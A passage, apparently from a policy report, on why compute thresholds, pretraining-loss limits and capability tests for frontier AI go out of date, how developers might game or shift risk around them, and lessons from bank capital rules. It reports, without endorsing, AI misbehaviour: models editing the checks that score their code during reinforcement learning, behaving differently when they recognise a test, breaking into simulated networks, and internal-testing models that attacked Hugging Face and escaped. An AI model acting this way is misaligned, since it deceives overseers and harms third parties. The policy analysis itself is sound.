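The forecasts support part of this complaint. At the chip prices in the earlier example, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. The American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP will have the same problem later. If the largest run grew fourfold a year from 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026, it would reach 1.6 × 10²⁸ in 2028, and a model just above the American threshold would have used less than 1% as much compute.

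The US leverage ratio also went out of date as the supply of government bonds grew 2.4-fold in a decade, and regulators took 12 years to adjust it. The compute used to train frontier models has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so a similar delay would leave a compute threshold far out of date.

### Equally capable models from less compute

A fixed threshold also misses more and more capable models as training methods improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, meaning that a developer can reach the same ability with a sixth of the compute. After t years, the compute needed to match a model that originally took 10²⁶ FLOP is

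10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ.

*California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, puts the historical rate much lower, at a doubling every 16 months, or about 1.7-fold a year. The last column gives the cost at the faster rate, with the same chip prices as before.

| Years later | Compute needed at sixfold a year | Compute needed at a doubling every 16 months | Cost at the faster rate |
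|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | $139 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | $23 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | $3.9 million |

After about 15 months at the faster rate, a developer could match the original model while staying below the EU's threshold. At the slower rate, this would take almost four and a half years. A legislature that revises its laws every few years might keep up with the slower rate but not the faster one.

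Recent evidence favours the faster rate, and even that may be too low for 2026. Ho and colleagues made their estimate before OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling seven times faster, a change Cotra and Denain date to February 2026. Some of that fall could be due to more compute, but much of it is probably due to better training methods.

### What Anthropic's figures mean under SB 53

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, by Kaplan's count, most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some at the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, far less than outsiders had assumed. This weakens Sacks's claim that 10²⁵ is a hundred times below the leading models, since some leading models must have used less than ten times that amount. It also casts doubt on the forecasts above, which rely on outside estimates of compute and so may count too many models above 10²⁶.

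If Anthropic trained a Claude model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a hypothetical figure consistent with the disclosure, the model would fall outside SB 53's incident reporting as well as its framework and release-report duties. The act's categories of critical safety incident require a frontier model to be involved, so Anthropic would not have to report an incident that involved only this model.

A single training run above 10²⁶ operations brings the company itself under the act, however little compute its later models use. Anthropic may qualify through its largest models, Mythos and Fable, according to a reply to backslashN's post. If none of Anthropic's training runs had exceeded 10²⁶ operations, the act would not cover the company, even with some of the best models in the world.

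However, SB 53 also counts the original training of any earlier model that the developer built on, and Anthropic's figure might leave that out. If Anthropic had spent 8 × 10²⁵ operations improving a model that originally took 5 × 10²⁵, the total under SB 53 would be 1.3 × 10²⁶, and the improved model would be a frontier model.

Number formats could cause another discrepancy. Chips can perform more operations per second with less precise numbers, and the act counts integer and floating-point operations without adjusting for precision. A company that counted its low-precision operations as a smaller number of high-precision ones would report a lower total. Anthropic's models may therefore be closer to the threshold than its statement suggests, or above it.

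### What pretraining loss misses

OpenAI's proposed limit on pretraining loss would keep up with better pretraining methods, but it would still go out of date because it doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning. Faisal gives the losses that Kaplan paired with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho and colleagues used public benchmark results to score the same models on a separate scale.

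| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index | Score from Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 | 1.77 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 | 2.28 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 | 2.51 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 | 2.09 |

The two scales rank the four models in the same order, so the result doesn't depend on Anthropic's private benchmarks. Ho and colleagues also found that the best models had been improving by about 0.55 points a year on their scale. At that rate, the gap of 0.42 between GPT-4.5 and o3 equals about nine months of progress, although GPT-4.5 had the lower loss.

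Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities, but not an upper one. A loss limit based on GPT-4o would therefore have permitted o3, which was released less than a year later.

### Tests that every leading model passes

Detailed rules depend on capability evaluations, which can become too easy within months. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer separate the best models.

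Tests of dangerous abilities have gone out of date just as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's small, weakly defended simulated network. On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The exercise had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. But the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken into that network, and AISI had no harder one on which to compare the two newer models.

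A saturated test still shows that a model has the ability it measures. If the law requires strong safeguards for any model that can break into a hardened network, both Astra models qualify. But regulators lose evidence about ability beyond that level. Two models that score 100% might differ greatly in their ability to attack a network with defenders, and regulators cannot tell from the test which of them belongs in a higher capability tier. A developer also can no longer argue for lighter safeguards by pointing to a hard test that its model failed.

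Regulators can replace an easy test with a harder one, but it takes time to learn what scores on the new test mean. Ho and colleagues point out that few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so their estimates of those benchmarks' difficulty are uncertain and probably too high. GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much better. A benchmark is most informative when some models do well on it and others don't, and this period can be short. A pass mark set in law when the test was new would be poorly calibrated, and by the time researchers had calibrated it, the best models might all be passing.

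Capability tiers should last longer than the tests used to assign models to them. OpenAI's definition of a Critical cybersecurity risk refers to attacks on well-protected real systems, so when Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the company needed new tests but could keep the definition. This suggests that the law should define the danger and leave the choice of tests to a body that can change them quickly.

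### Standards that arrive after the duties

Detailed technical rules can take longer to write than they stay useful. The EU's AI Act sets broad requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as AI systems that screen job applicants, and relies on European standards bodies to turn them into technical specifications. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. In May 2023 the European Commission asked for these standards by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed the deadline.

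In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the duties. Duties for uses such as recruitment, due in August 2026, would start once standards or other support were ready, and by December 2027 at the latest. Duties for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, would move from August 2027 to August 2028 at the latest. Companies would have longer to prepare, but people whom a recruitment system treated unfairly would wait up to 16 months longer for protection.

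The duties for frontier models are separate and began in August 2025 as planned, but their guidance was also late. The Code of Practice was due by 2 May 2025 and appeared on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties took effect. The Code's duty to use state-of-the-art methods goes out of date less quickly, but developers and the AI Office still have to agree on what counts as state of the art, which changes with each generation of models.

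A compute threshold needs no such preparation, and a developer could apply it on the day a law passed. But it is harder to notice when a threshold has stopped working. Nearly perfect scores show that a test is too easy, whereas a threshold still clearly separates the models above it from those below after it has stopped tracking danger. Outsiders learned how many Claude models were below the American threshold only because Anthropic told them.

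### Ways of updating a rule

A compute threshold can go out of date in two ways, and a legislature has to decide which one to correct before updating it. The obvious response is to raise the threshold if too many models exceed it and to lower it if dangerous models fall below it. No single threshold can fix both problems when they occur together.

If California lowered its threshold sixfold every year to keep up with efficiency, the threshold would reach 10²³ FLOP in just under four years. Epoch AI estimated that at least 324 models already exceeded that level in May 2025. The lower threshold would track a fixed level of ability more closely, but it would also cover hundreds of ordinary models. A law aimed only at the most advanced developers could instead raise the threshold and stop covering older models.

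The quickest way to update an outdated threshold is to let an official change it. The AI Act allows the Commission to amend its threshold for reasons such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block. An earlier version of SB 53 gave California's Attorney General a similar power over the definition of a covered developer. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), legislators removed that power to address opponents' concerns and replaced it with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology.

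The California Department of Technology's recommendations must address whether the definition of a frontier model still applies to models at the frontier, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, but only the legislature can act on them. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. If the legislature accepted them and the change took effect a year later, efficiency could have improved sixfold in the meantime. A threshold that was right when the department recommended it would then be six times too high when it took effect.

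California may have an earlier chance to revise the act. In November 2026 the state announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

Another remedy is a threshold that adjusts automatically. Kumar and Manning considered one that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Their median forecast was that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. Regulators could plan for that number much more easily than for one that keeps rising.

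But a relative threshold would make the other problem worse. If the largest run took 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would be 10²⁶, and the Claude model with 8 × 10²⁵ would fall just below it. If the largest run then grew fourfold, the threshold would rise to 4 × 10²⁶, and a model as efficient as the Claude model could be at the frontier with a fifth of that compute. A rival's bigger run could also release a developer from its duties without making its model any safer. And regulators would need to know the size of the largest run, which companies seldom publish.

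According to Faisal, Kaplan proposes using several measures instead of relying on one training measure. They are a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the results. This combination should go out of date more slowly, because a new training method that bypassed one measure might still show up in another. But each measure would need its own updates, and the capability score would depend on benchmarks that saturate.

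Legislators can also make a rule expire. *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) argues that laws tend to survive even when they work badly, because companies organise themselves around them. It gives the example of compute thresholds, which are meant for a few exceptional models but will eventually apply to ordinary ones. If legislators must act, Dickinson and Frazier want three safeguards: a sunset clause, which ends a law unless the legislature renews it; a sunrise clause, which delays the law until the regulator is ready; and a retrospective review, which checks whether the law reduced harm.

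The Commission's proposal to tie its high-risk duties to the arrival of standards is a kind of sunrise clause. It sets a final date so that slow standard-setters cannot delay the duties forever. California's annual review is a narrower version of the third safeguard, since it examines the act's definitions but not whether the act prevents harm. A sunset clause is riskier in this field. If a divided legislature failed to renew a frontier AI law, developers' duties under it would end even if their models had become more dangerous. A legislature could reduce that risk by letting only the number expire and requiring a regulator to set a new one.

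Dickinson and Frazier doubt that politicians will adopt these safeguards, and would rely mainly on courts. General legal standards such as reasonable care don't need a new definition for each generation of models. California's lawsuit against OpenAI partly supports this argument, because the Attorney General relied on older, general laws after SB 53's incident rules failed to cover the Hugging Face attack. But courts usually act after someone has been harmed, which is too late for a catastrophe. A judge deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would also have to work out which tests and safeguards were adequate at the time.

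## How each kind of rule is gamed and where it moves the risk

Companies can defeat an up-to-date rule in two ways. Gaming changes the measured number without changing the risk, as when German banks gave their supervisor optimistic estimates of default. Risk-shifting leaves the number accurate but moves the risk to something the rule doesn't measure, as when a bank at its leverage limit swaps government bonds for company loans. An auditor can catch gaming by checking the number, but the same check would miss the bank's switch to company loans because every figure would be correct.

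### What counts as training compute

It is hard to decide which operations count as training compute, so developers may be able to game a compute threshold even though chips and the hours they ran leave records. According to Epoch AI, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act, so the rest hardly mattered. Developers now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, synthetic data (training text that another model writes) and distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. Regulations often miss this compute. Cohere warned that developers might game thresholds instead of reducing risks, and suggested that policymakers define the calculation more clearly.

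The definition can decide whether a law applies. The figures below are for an invented model.

| What the developer used operations for | Operations | Running total | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final pretraining run | 7.5 × 10²⁵ | 7.5 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 × 10²⁵ | 8.5 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Generating synthetic data | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.05 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
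| A version the developer abandoned | 1 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Training the teacher that wrote the synthetic data | 9 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

Developers repeat calculations because storing every intermediate result would take too much memory. This can add about two operations per parameter per token to the usual six, an increase of about a third.

For a time, only the industry had published rules for counting compute. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* leaves out of the count repeated calculations, which don't make a model more capable, and abandoned versions, because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. It gives no rule for synthetic data or teacher models. If regulators accepted a count of 8.5 × 10²⁵, the model would fall below the American threshold.

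These exclusions are reasonable for an ordinary failed experiment, but a developer could exploit them by training a large model, using it to write training data for a smaller one and then abandoning the large model. The developer could argue that the smaller model contained no part of the larger one, even though it had learned from it.

The AI Act closes some of this gap. Under one of its recitals, which guide how courts and regulators read the law, compute used to generate synthetic data counts along with compute used for pretraining and fine-tuning. In a submission, industry asked for an end to this tracking, arguing that developers are unlikely to use a whole synthetic dataset in the final training mix. That may be true, but a developer that generates ten texts and keeps one has still used the compute for all ten.

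Reinforcement learning raises the same question, because a model may make many attempts at a task and learn from only a few. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. A developer that generates ten attempts of equal length and learns from one therefore uses 26 operations per parameter for each token in the attempt it keeps. If it counted only the learning, it would report 6 of the 26, or 23%.

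Even with an agreed list of activities, the total depends on how it is calculated. The Frontier Model Forum accepts either a formula based on the model's design or the number of chip-days multiplied by the chip's peak speed. In the earlier example, 10,000 chips each ran for 90 days at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which the formula would put at 3 × 10²⁵ operations in total. If each chip's peak speed were 10¹⁵, the second method would give 7.8 × 10²⁵. The formula is more precise, but a developer close to a threshold would also have reason to prefer it because it gives a lower total. The Forum would also allow approximations that change the total by less than 5%, so a developer at 1.04 × 10²⁶ could report a figure just below 10²⁶.

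Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that, as a guide, the European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. A company that added 10²⁴ operations to a model that took 1.2 × 10²⁶ would be adding less than 1%, so it would normally fall outside the EU's duties for providers. The modified model would still meet California's definition of a frontier model, because that definition counts the original training.

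The Commission's guidelines now have an annex on determining training compute, as BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* notes. The leverage ratio became complicated to define in much the same way. A bank can lose money on a loan it has promised but not yet made, or on a derivative (a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate) that is worth nothing today, so the Basel Committee had to decide how much of each to include in total exposures.

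Counting everything would discourage some useful work, such as safety training by a developer just below a threshold. Exempting safety training would give that developer a reason to describe other training as safety work. But the choice of what to count matters only near the threshold, because the totals in the table differ by a factor of about three. A model with a final pretraining run of 10²⁷ operations would exceed the American threshold under any of these definitions.

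### Making a model look worse at prediction

A limit on pretraining loss would be easier to game. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Kaplan's argument that a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable.

Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would give a probability of zero to any text containing that letter, which makes its loss infinite. Anyone would notice that, but a smaller distortion could be enough. Suppose a model with a loss of 0.70 learns to give a probability of one in a billion to certain words that make up 1 in 200 tokens of the test text. Each of those tokens then has a loss of about 20.7, and the average becomes

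0.995 × 0.70 + 0.005 × 20.7 ≈ 0.80.

The model would appear to be well within a limit of 0.75, and later training could restore the missing words.

Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to catch the worst cases. Auditors could read the training code and data, or train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. A change with a plausible technical purpose would be harder to judge. For example, if a company trained its model to predict several tokens at once, auditors might not be able to tell whether the company wanted a better model or a worse score. No developer is subject to a loss limit yet, so this kind of gaming is only a prediction.

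### Tests that developers run on themselves

Developers want high scores on tests they use for advertising and low scores on tests that could trigger safeguards. Training for the test can produce either. A model that has seen a benchmark's answers will score higher than its ability warrants, which is why OpenAI built a new version of ExploitBench for Astra. A model that has learned to refuse a test's questions about pathogens may score low on that test but still answer similar questions when they are worded differently.

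A developer can game a test threshold through selective reporting, without changing the model. Suppose a law requires extra safeguards for any model that scores at least 45% on a test of 100 tasks, and a model has a 50% chance of solving each task. A single run has a 14% chance of scoring below 45%. If the developer runs the test five times and reports only the lowest score, the chance that the reported score is below 45% rises to 52%.

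Developers can also get different results without trying to mislead anyone. If a model has a 20% chance of completing an attack each time it tries, a developer that allows one attempt will usually record a failure, while one that allows ten has an 89% chance of recording at least one success. Both reports would be accurate, but they might put the same model in different capability tiers.

Models can also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it from how they would in ordinary use.

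Of these problems, differences between developers' methods have the clearest evidence, including GovAI's findings on biological risk. Showing that developers choose methods to get low scores is much harder, because AI has no counterpart to the loan defaults that exposed the German banks. Outsiders will also find it harder to tell self-serving errors from honest ones as abilities become harder to measure, which Kinniment and colleagues report is happening for AI research.

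A regulator could make selective reporting harder by requiring developers to register their tests in advance and report every run. It could also have someone other than the developer run the tests. In November 2026 the Governor of California published recommendations that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. An independent tester has less reason to hide a high score, but two testers could still disagree unless the standards fixed details such as the number of attempts.

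### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Even if auditors could measure loss perfectly, a loss limit could move risk to a later stage of training. Kaplan argues that a limit on pretraining alone could lead developers to rely more on reinforcement learning. In Faisal's account of the argument, they might pretrain smaller models and train them harder afterwards, which could be less safe.

The danger is that reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more common, even when the model hasn't done the task properly. For example, if a model is scored on whether its program passes a set of checks, and it can edit those checks, it may get a perfect score without writing a working program. Anthropic has thousands of training environments, each with its own tasks and scoring, and 凤凰网科技 reports that the company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

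In criticising a rival's proposal, Anthropic was also admitting a weakness in its own training. OpenAI has acted as if it shares the concern. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

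These incidents show that reinforcement learning can go wrong, but not how much more dangerous it is than pretraining. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) observes that qualitative arguments dominate the debate about why training makes some traits more common, and proposes a way to measure the pressures involved. Until such measurements are available for frontier models, regulators cannot say how much extra reinforcement learning would cancel the benefit of a loss limit.

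Developers may also find it hard to replace pretraining. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a model learns 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training with reinforcement learning than with pretraining. But a small amount of information can be very useful, as OpenAI's o1 and o3 showed.

A developer that met a loss limit this way would be like the bank that meets a leverage limit by holding riskier assets, but would lack the bank's capital to absorb losses. A loss limit only provides extra time, and reinforcement learning could reduce it.

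Larsen and colleagues reply that companies could add limits on later training. This answers the complaint that reinforcement learning would continue, but is a weaker answer to Kaplan's complaint that it would increase. A limit on a model's capability after all training would address both complaints, but developers would have to agree on a test.

Companies have already shifted towards reinforcement learning, though not because of a loss limit. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes them turning to other methods as evidence grew that larger pretraining runs were bringing diminishing returns. A loss limit would strengthen this trend, which began for commercial and technical reasons, though by how much is uncertain.

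### From training to inference

Developers can also replace some training compute with inference compute. *Beyond Training* suggests that a model that reasons for longer or makes repeated attempts might need only 10²⁴ operations of training to reach a capability that takes 10²⁶ in a model that answers immediately.

This substitution works best when a model has to produce few answers. Suppose a 500-billion-parameter model trained with 10²⁶ operations uses about 10¹⁵ to write a 1,000-token answer, and a model trained with 10²⁴ needs 10¹⁸ to write one as good. The second developer saves 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations in training but uses almost 10¹⁸ more on each answer, so its total stays lower until it has produced about 100 million answers. A popular chatbot could reach that number quickly. A company that wanted a few thousand very good answers for its own AI research would need little extra computation,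 so the method is most attractive for internal work, which is the hardest for outsiders to see.

When a bank swaps bonds for company loans, the loans still count in its total exposures, but inference compute does not count toward a training threshold. Inference compute can also increase after the developer has done everything the law requires, if a customer runs the model for longer, whereas a depositor's spending does not make a bank's assets riskier.

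Reasoning models already use much more inference compute than their predecessors, apparently because this improves their performance. There is no public evidence that a developer has shifted compute from training to inference to stay below a legal threshold.

### Progress stored up behind a cap

A cap on what companies may train doesn't stop them from learning how to train better models. Lorica lists this among Anthropic's concerns about limiting pretraining. Researchers call this unused progress an overhang, and it could produce a sudden jump in capability when the cap ends.

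Suppose a cap stops models from improving for a year while research into better methods continues at half its usual speed. When the cap ends, developers have six months' worth of unused advances. If they apply these over two months while research returns to full speed, models make eight months' worth of progress in those two months, four times the usual rate. Models are then six months behind where they would have been without the cap, and they stay six months behind if research continues at its usual speed. If research had continued at full speed during the cap, models would have caught up completely by month 14.

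The AI Futures Project accepts this objection but thinks delay can still be worthwhile. Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a temporary limit harmful on balance only if the faster progress afterwards does more damage than the extra time prevents. In the first version of the example, people gain six months but must then cope with two months of very fast progress. Whether that is a good exchange may depend on whether they use the extra time to improve monitoring.

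A gradual end would help. If developers had to spread the six months of stored advances over a year, models would improve at only 1.5 times the usual rate and reach the same level in month 20. The regulator would have to keep enforcing limits during that year, when companies would already have the methods to go faster.

Larsen and colleagues would prefer a loss limit that also restricted research into better pretraining. Otherwise, a company could break the agreement and catch up quickly, or someone could steal the unused methods. They point out that other ways of pacing create overhangs too. Under a cap on research compute, companies have spare chips they could switch back to research, and under a deployment lag, they have stronger models waiting for use. Pachocki's proposal would create a somewhat smaller overhang than a cap on all capabilities because training after pretraining could continue,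 which is the same feature that worries Kaplan.

The banking comparison is weakest here. A bank that responds to a leverage limit by buying riskier assets takes the risk while it still has to hold the capital, but stored progress becomes most dangerous after the limit is gone. A closer comparison is a bank that spends a year arranging risky loans and makes them all on the day the rule expires.

No frontier developer has yet worked under such a cap, so the size of the effect is unknown. Faisal mentions Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model by six weeks, but a delay that short probably won't reveal much.

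### Whether developers have stayed below a threshold on purpose

*Beyond Training* describes four ways to build a frontier model below a compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model it already has, or use more inference compute. There is no public evidence that any developer has kept a model below a threshold to escape regulation.

Most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations, but that alone doesn't show that the company was avoiding a threshold. It published this information itself, and Kaplan attributes its progress mainly to better algorithms. Compute is also expensive, so developers have a reason to save it whether or not a law applies. A developer that stopped at 9 × 10²⁵ to avoid a safety framework would have the same figure as one that stopped there because more training wasn't worth the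 money.

A gap in a law can matter even when nobody exploits it on purpose. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still in internal testing, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. None of these incidents triggered California's law. OpenAI has since asked the state to cover models during training and evaluation, which suggests it was not deliberately keeping its risks there.

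Companies have a fairly weak incentive to avoid today's American thresholds because the duties are light and the fines are small. They would have a much stronger incentive to avoid a cap that stopped them from training their next model. The lack of known avoidance so far is therefore weak evidence of how they would respond to a cap.

Tax economists look for avoidance by checking whether unusually many people report incomes just below a threshold. Regulators could likewise check whether unusually many models are trained with compute just below a legal threshold, but they would need compute figures for models on both sides of it. The state laws require nothing, including these figures, from a developer whose models all stay below the threshold.

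## Whether frontier AI meets the conditions under which simple rules do better

Even if every developer reported honestly, a detailed rule could still do worse than a simple one, because it may need more evidence than anyone has. Statisticians can say fairly precisely when this happens. *Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2014), by Bank of England staff and psychologists at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, applied the statisticians' reasoning to bank regulation. It extended Haldane and Madouros's finding that simple leverage ratios predicted which large banks would fail.

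### Bias and variance

Any rule that predicts something from past data makes errors, which have three parts:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is how far a rule's predictions are from the truth on average, usually because the rule is too crude to capture the real pattern. Variance is how much its predictions depend on the particular data used to build it. Noise is whatever no rule could predict. A detailed rule tends to have low bias because it can fit almost any pattern, but it also fits accidents in past data that won't recur in the same way. A simple rule has more bias and less variance.

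Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, showed this with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves to random samples of 30 observations and used them to predict temperatures on days outside the sample. The most flexible curves fit the samples most closely but predicted badly. The best predictor was a curve with at most three turning points. They then invented a temperature pattern so that they would know the right answer. A curve too simple to match that pattern still predicted better than a very flexible one that could have matched it exactly.

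Investors face the same problem. The standard way to optimise a portfolio requires estimates of each asset's average return, its volatility and how it moves with every other asset. For 25 assets, this takes 350 estimates (25 + 25 + 300). An investor who puts an equal share into each asset needs no estimates. Using figures from the US stock market, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, calculated that the optimised portfolio needs about 3,000 months of data, or 250 years, before it outperforms equal shares. With 50 assets, it needs 1,325 estimates and about 6,000 months of data.

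Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the comparison with data up to 2023. They measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, the return above that of a safe investment divided by volatility. For a set of US industries, the optimised portfolio scored 0.55 when chosen with hindsight, but only 0.06 when chosen using just the previous ten years of data. Equal shares scored 0.22. But on another dataset, the optimised portfolio scored 0.42 and equal shares scored 0.19. No strategy beat equal shares consistently, although on some datasets more strategies beat them than in the original study.

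Simple rules are therefore better only in some circumstances. Informa Connect's conference report quotes Gigerenzer as saying that complex methods tend to do better when uncertainty is low, alternatives are few and data are plentiful, and simple methods when the opposite holds. Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer (2022) add in *Modeling fast-and-frugal heuristics* that the simple method's advantage shrinks as data accumulate, until the complex method overtakes it.

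### When simple capital rules did better

Aikman and colleagues tested this on bank capital. They used the record of corporate bond defaults from 1920 to 2011 to simulate 100 histories, each 100,000 years long, and compared three rules for company loans. The first required capital of 8% for every loan, as Basel I did. The second used a few fixed weights based on credit ratings. The third and most detailed was the model-based rule from Basel II, which estimated the chance of default from the previous five years.

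The model-based rule is meant to let losses exceed capital only once in 1,000 years. In the simulation, losses exceeded capital about ten times as often, while neither of the simpler rules failed on a typical loan portfolio. After a few calm years, the last crisis dropped out of the model's data and the capital requirement fell, so the bank had too little capital when the next crisis came.

The simpler rules also required more capital on average, which could explain their success. But when Aikman and colleagues scaled down the fixed weights to require the same average capital as the model, the fixed weights still did better. The model did worse as extreme losses became more common. It improved with more data and needed about 20 years' worth to meet its target.

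The result reversed for the riskiest loans. Losses exceeded capital in 30% of years under the flat 8% rule but in 6.4% under the model-based rule, which required two to three times as much capital for these loans. A flat rule protects poorly when it is set too low for the risk.

These results and the work on heuristics (simple rules that ignore some of the available information) suggest six conditions to check before choosing a simple rule.

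| Condition | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Few observed failures | A detailed rule has too little data for its many estimates |
| Rare and extreme losses | Quiet years make the danger look smaller than it is |
| A changing environment | Older data no longer describe current risks |
| Regulated parties who adapt | A detailed rule has more inputs to manipulate |
| A simple measure that still tracks the risk | Without one, a simple rule's bias outweighs its low variance |
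| Tolerable costs of misclassification | A crude rule will put some cases on the wrong side of the line |

### Few failures and extreme losses

Frontier AI clearly meets the condition of few observed failures, which favours simple rules. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to set the weights in a formula such as Mehta's.

However, the argument for simple rules is weaker for a compute threshold than for equal shares in a portfolio. An investor can divide money equally without estimating anything, whereas a legislature has to choose a number. Aikman and colleagues compared 42 banks that failed with 74 that survived, and found that a leverage ratio of 4.15% best separated the two groups. Nobody can calibrate a threshold of 10²⁶ operations this way, so its bias is unknown, although its variance is low.

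AI probably also meets the condition of rare and extreme losses, although the evidence is mostly indirect. One stolen set of weights or one pathogen could harm far more people than all the smaller incidents before it. A developer that has gone three years without a serious incident may conclude that its safeguards are stronger than necessary, just as the simulated banks reduced their capital after a calm period.

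The case for simple rules is strongest for catastrophic AI harms and weak for common ones. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) distinguishes everyday supervision, where data are plentiful and mistakes do little damage, from the prevention of financial crises. A typical developed country has a systemic crisis in only one year out of 43, and every crisis differs in its details. Similarly, an AI developer with many users can learn from frequent attempts to get round its filters and make detailed improvements, but it can't refine its defences against an epidemic that way.

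The reversal for the riskiest loans suggests that a simple AI rule could also fail in the most dangerous cases. Modest duties for every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations might be more than enough for most of them but far too little for one that can break into hardened networks. The possibility of extreme losses supports a simple rule only if the rule is strict enough for the worst cases or the most capable models face further requirements.

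### Change and adaptation

Simple rules do better in a changing environment, and AI fits that condition better than banking does. The simulated model needed about 20 years of data, and even then the data helps only if the economy stays roughly the same. The first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so regulators have just over two years of experience with the kind of model that now leads the field.

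Google Flu Trends shows that a detailed method can do worse than a simple rule when conditions change quickly. Google's engineers tested 450 million algorithms to find the one that best predicted flu-related visits to doctors from people's searches. The chosen algorithm missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009, which began in spring, because it had learned that flu comes in winter. In response, the engineers increased the number of search terms from 45 to about 160. In Behavioral Scientist's *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, Gigerenzer compares the algorithm with a rule that predicts the same figure as last week. Over eight years, Google's average error was 0.38 percentage points and the simple rule's was 0.20.

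The simple rule for predicting flu worked because it used a new figure every week. Keeping a compute threshold set in 2023 is more like predicting flu in 2026 from one week's figure in 2023. Rapid change therefore favours rules with few inputs, provided their numbers are kept up to date.

A simple rule can also target the wrong danger. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) recalls that the authorities first worried that passengers on steam trains would suffocate above 20 miles an hour, and neglected the much greater danger of exploding pressure vessels. The article recommends revising rules as evidence arrives, which is easier when a rule has few parts. But regulators have to look for other dangers to find them, and a speed limit alone would not have produced evidence about boilers.

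Developers have the means and some motive to adapt to either kind of rule, but there is little evidence so far that they have done so to avoid AI laws. Aikman and colleagues argue that gaming is easier to spot under simple rules. But their simulation leaves out how banks respond to the rules, and in their data on real banks, the leverage ratio predicted failure less well in the United States, where it was already a legal requirement. They accept that relying on one measure encourages companies to shift risk elsewhere.

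Adaptation therefore favours a few simple measures over either a single number or a long formula. Aikman and colleagues built an example for banks, a decision tree with four questions:

1. Is the leverage ratio below 4.1%? If so, flag the bank.
2. Is the market value of its shares below 16.8% of its risk-weighted assets? If so, flag it.
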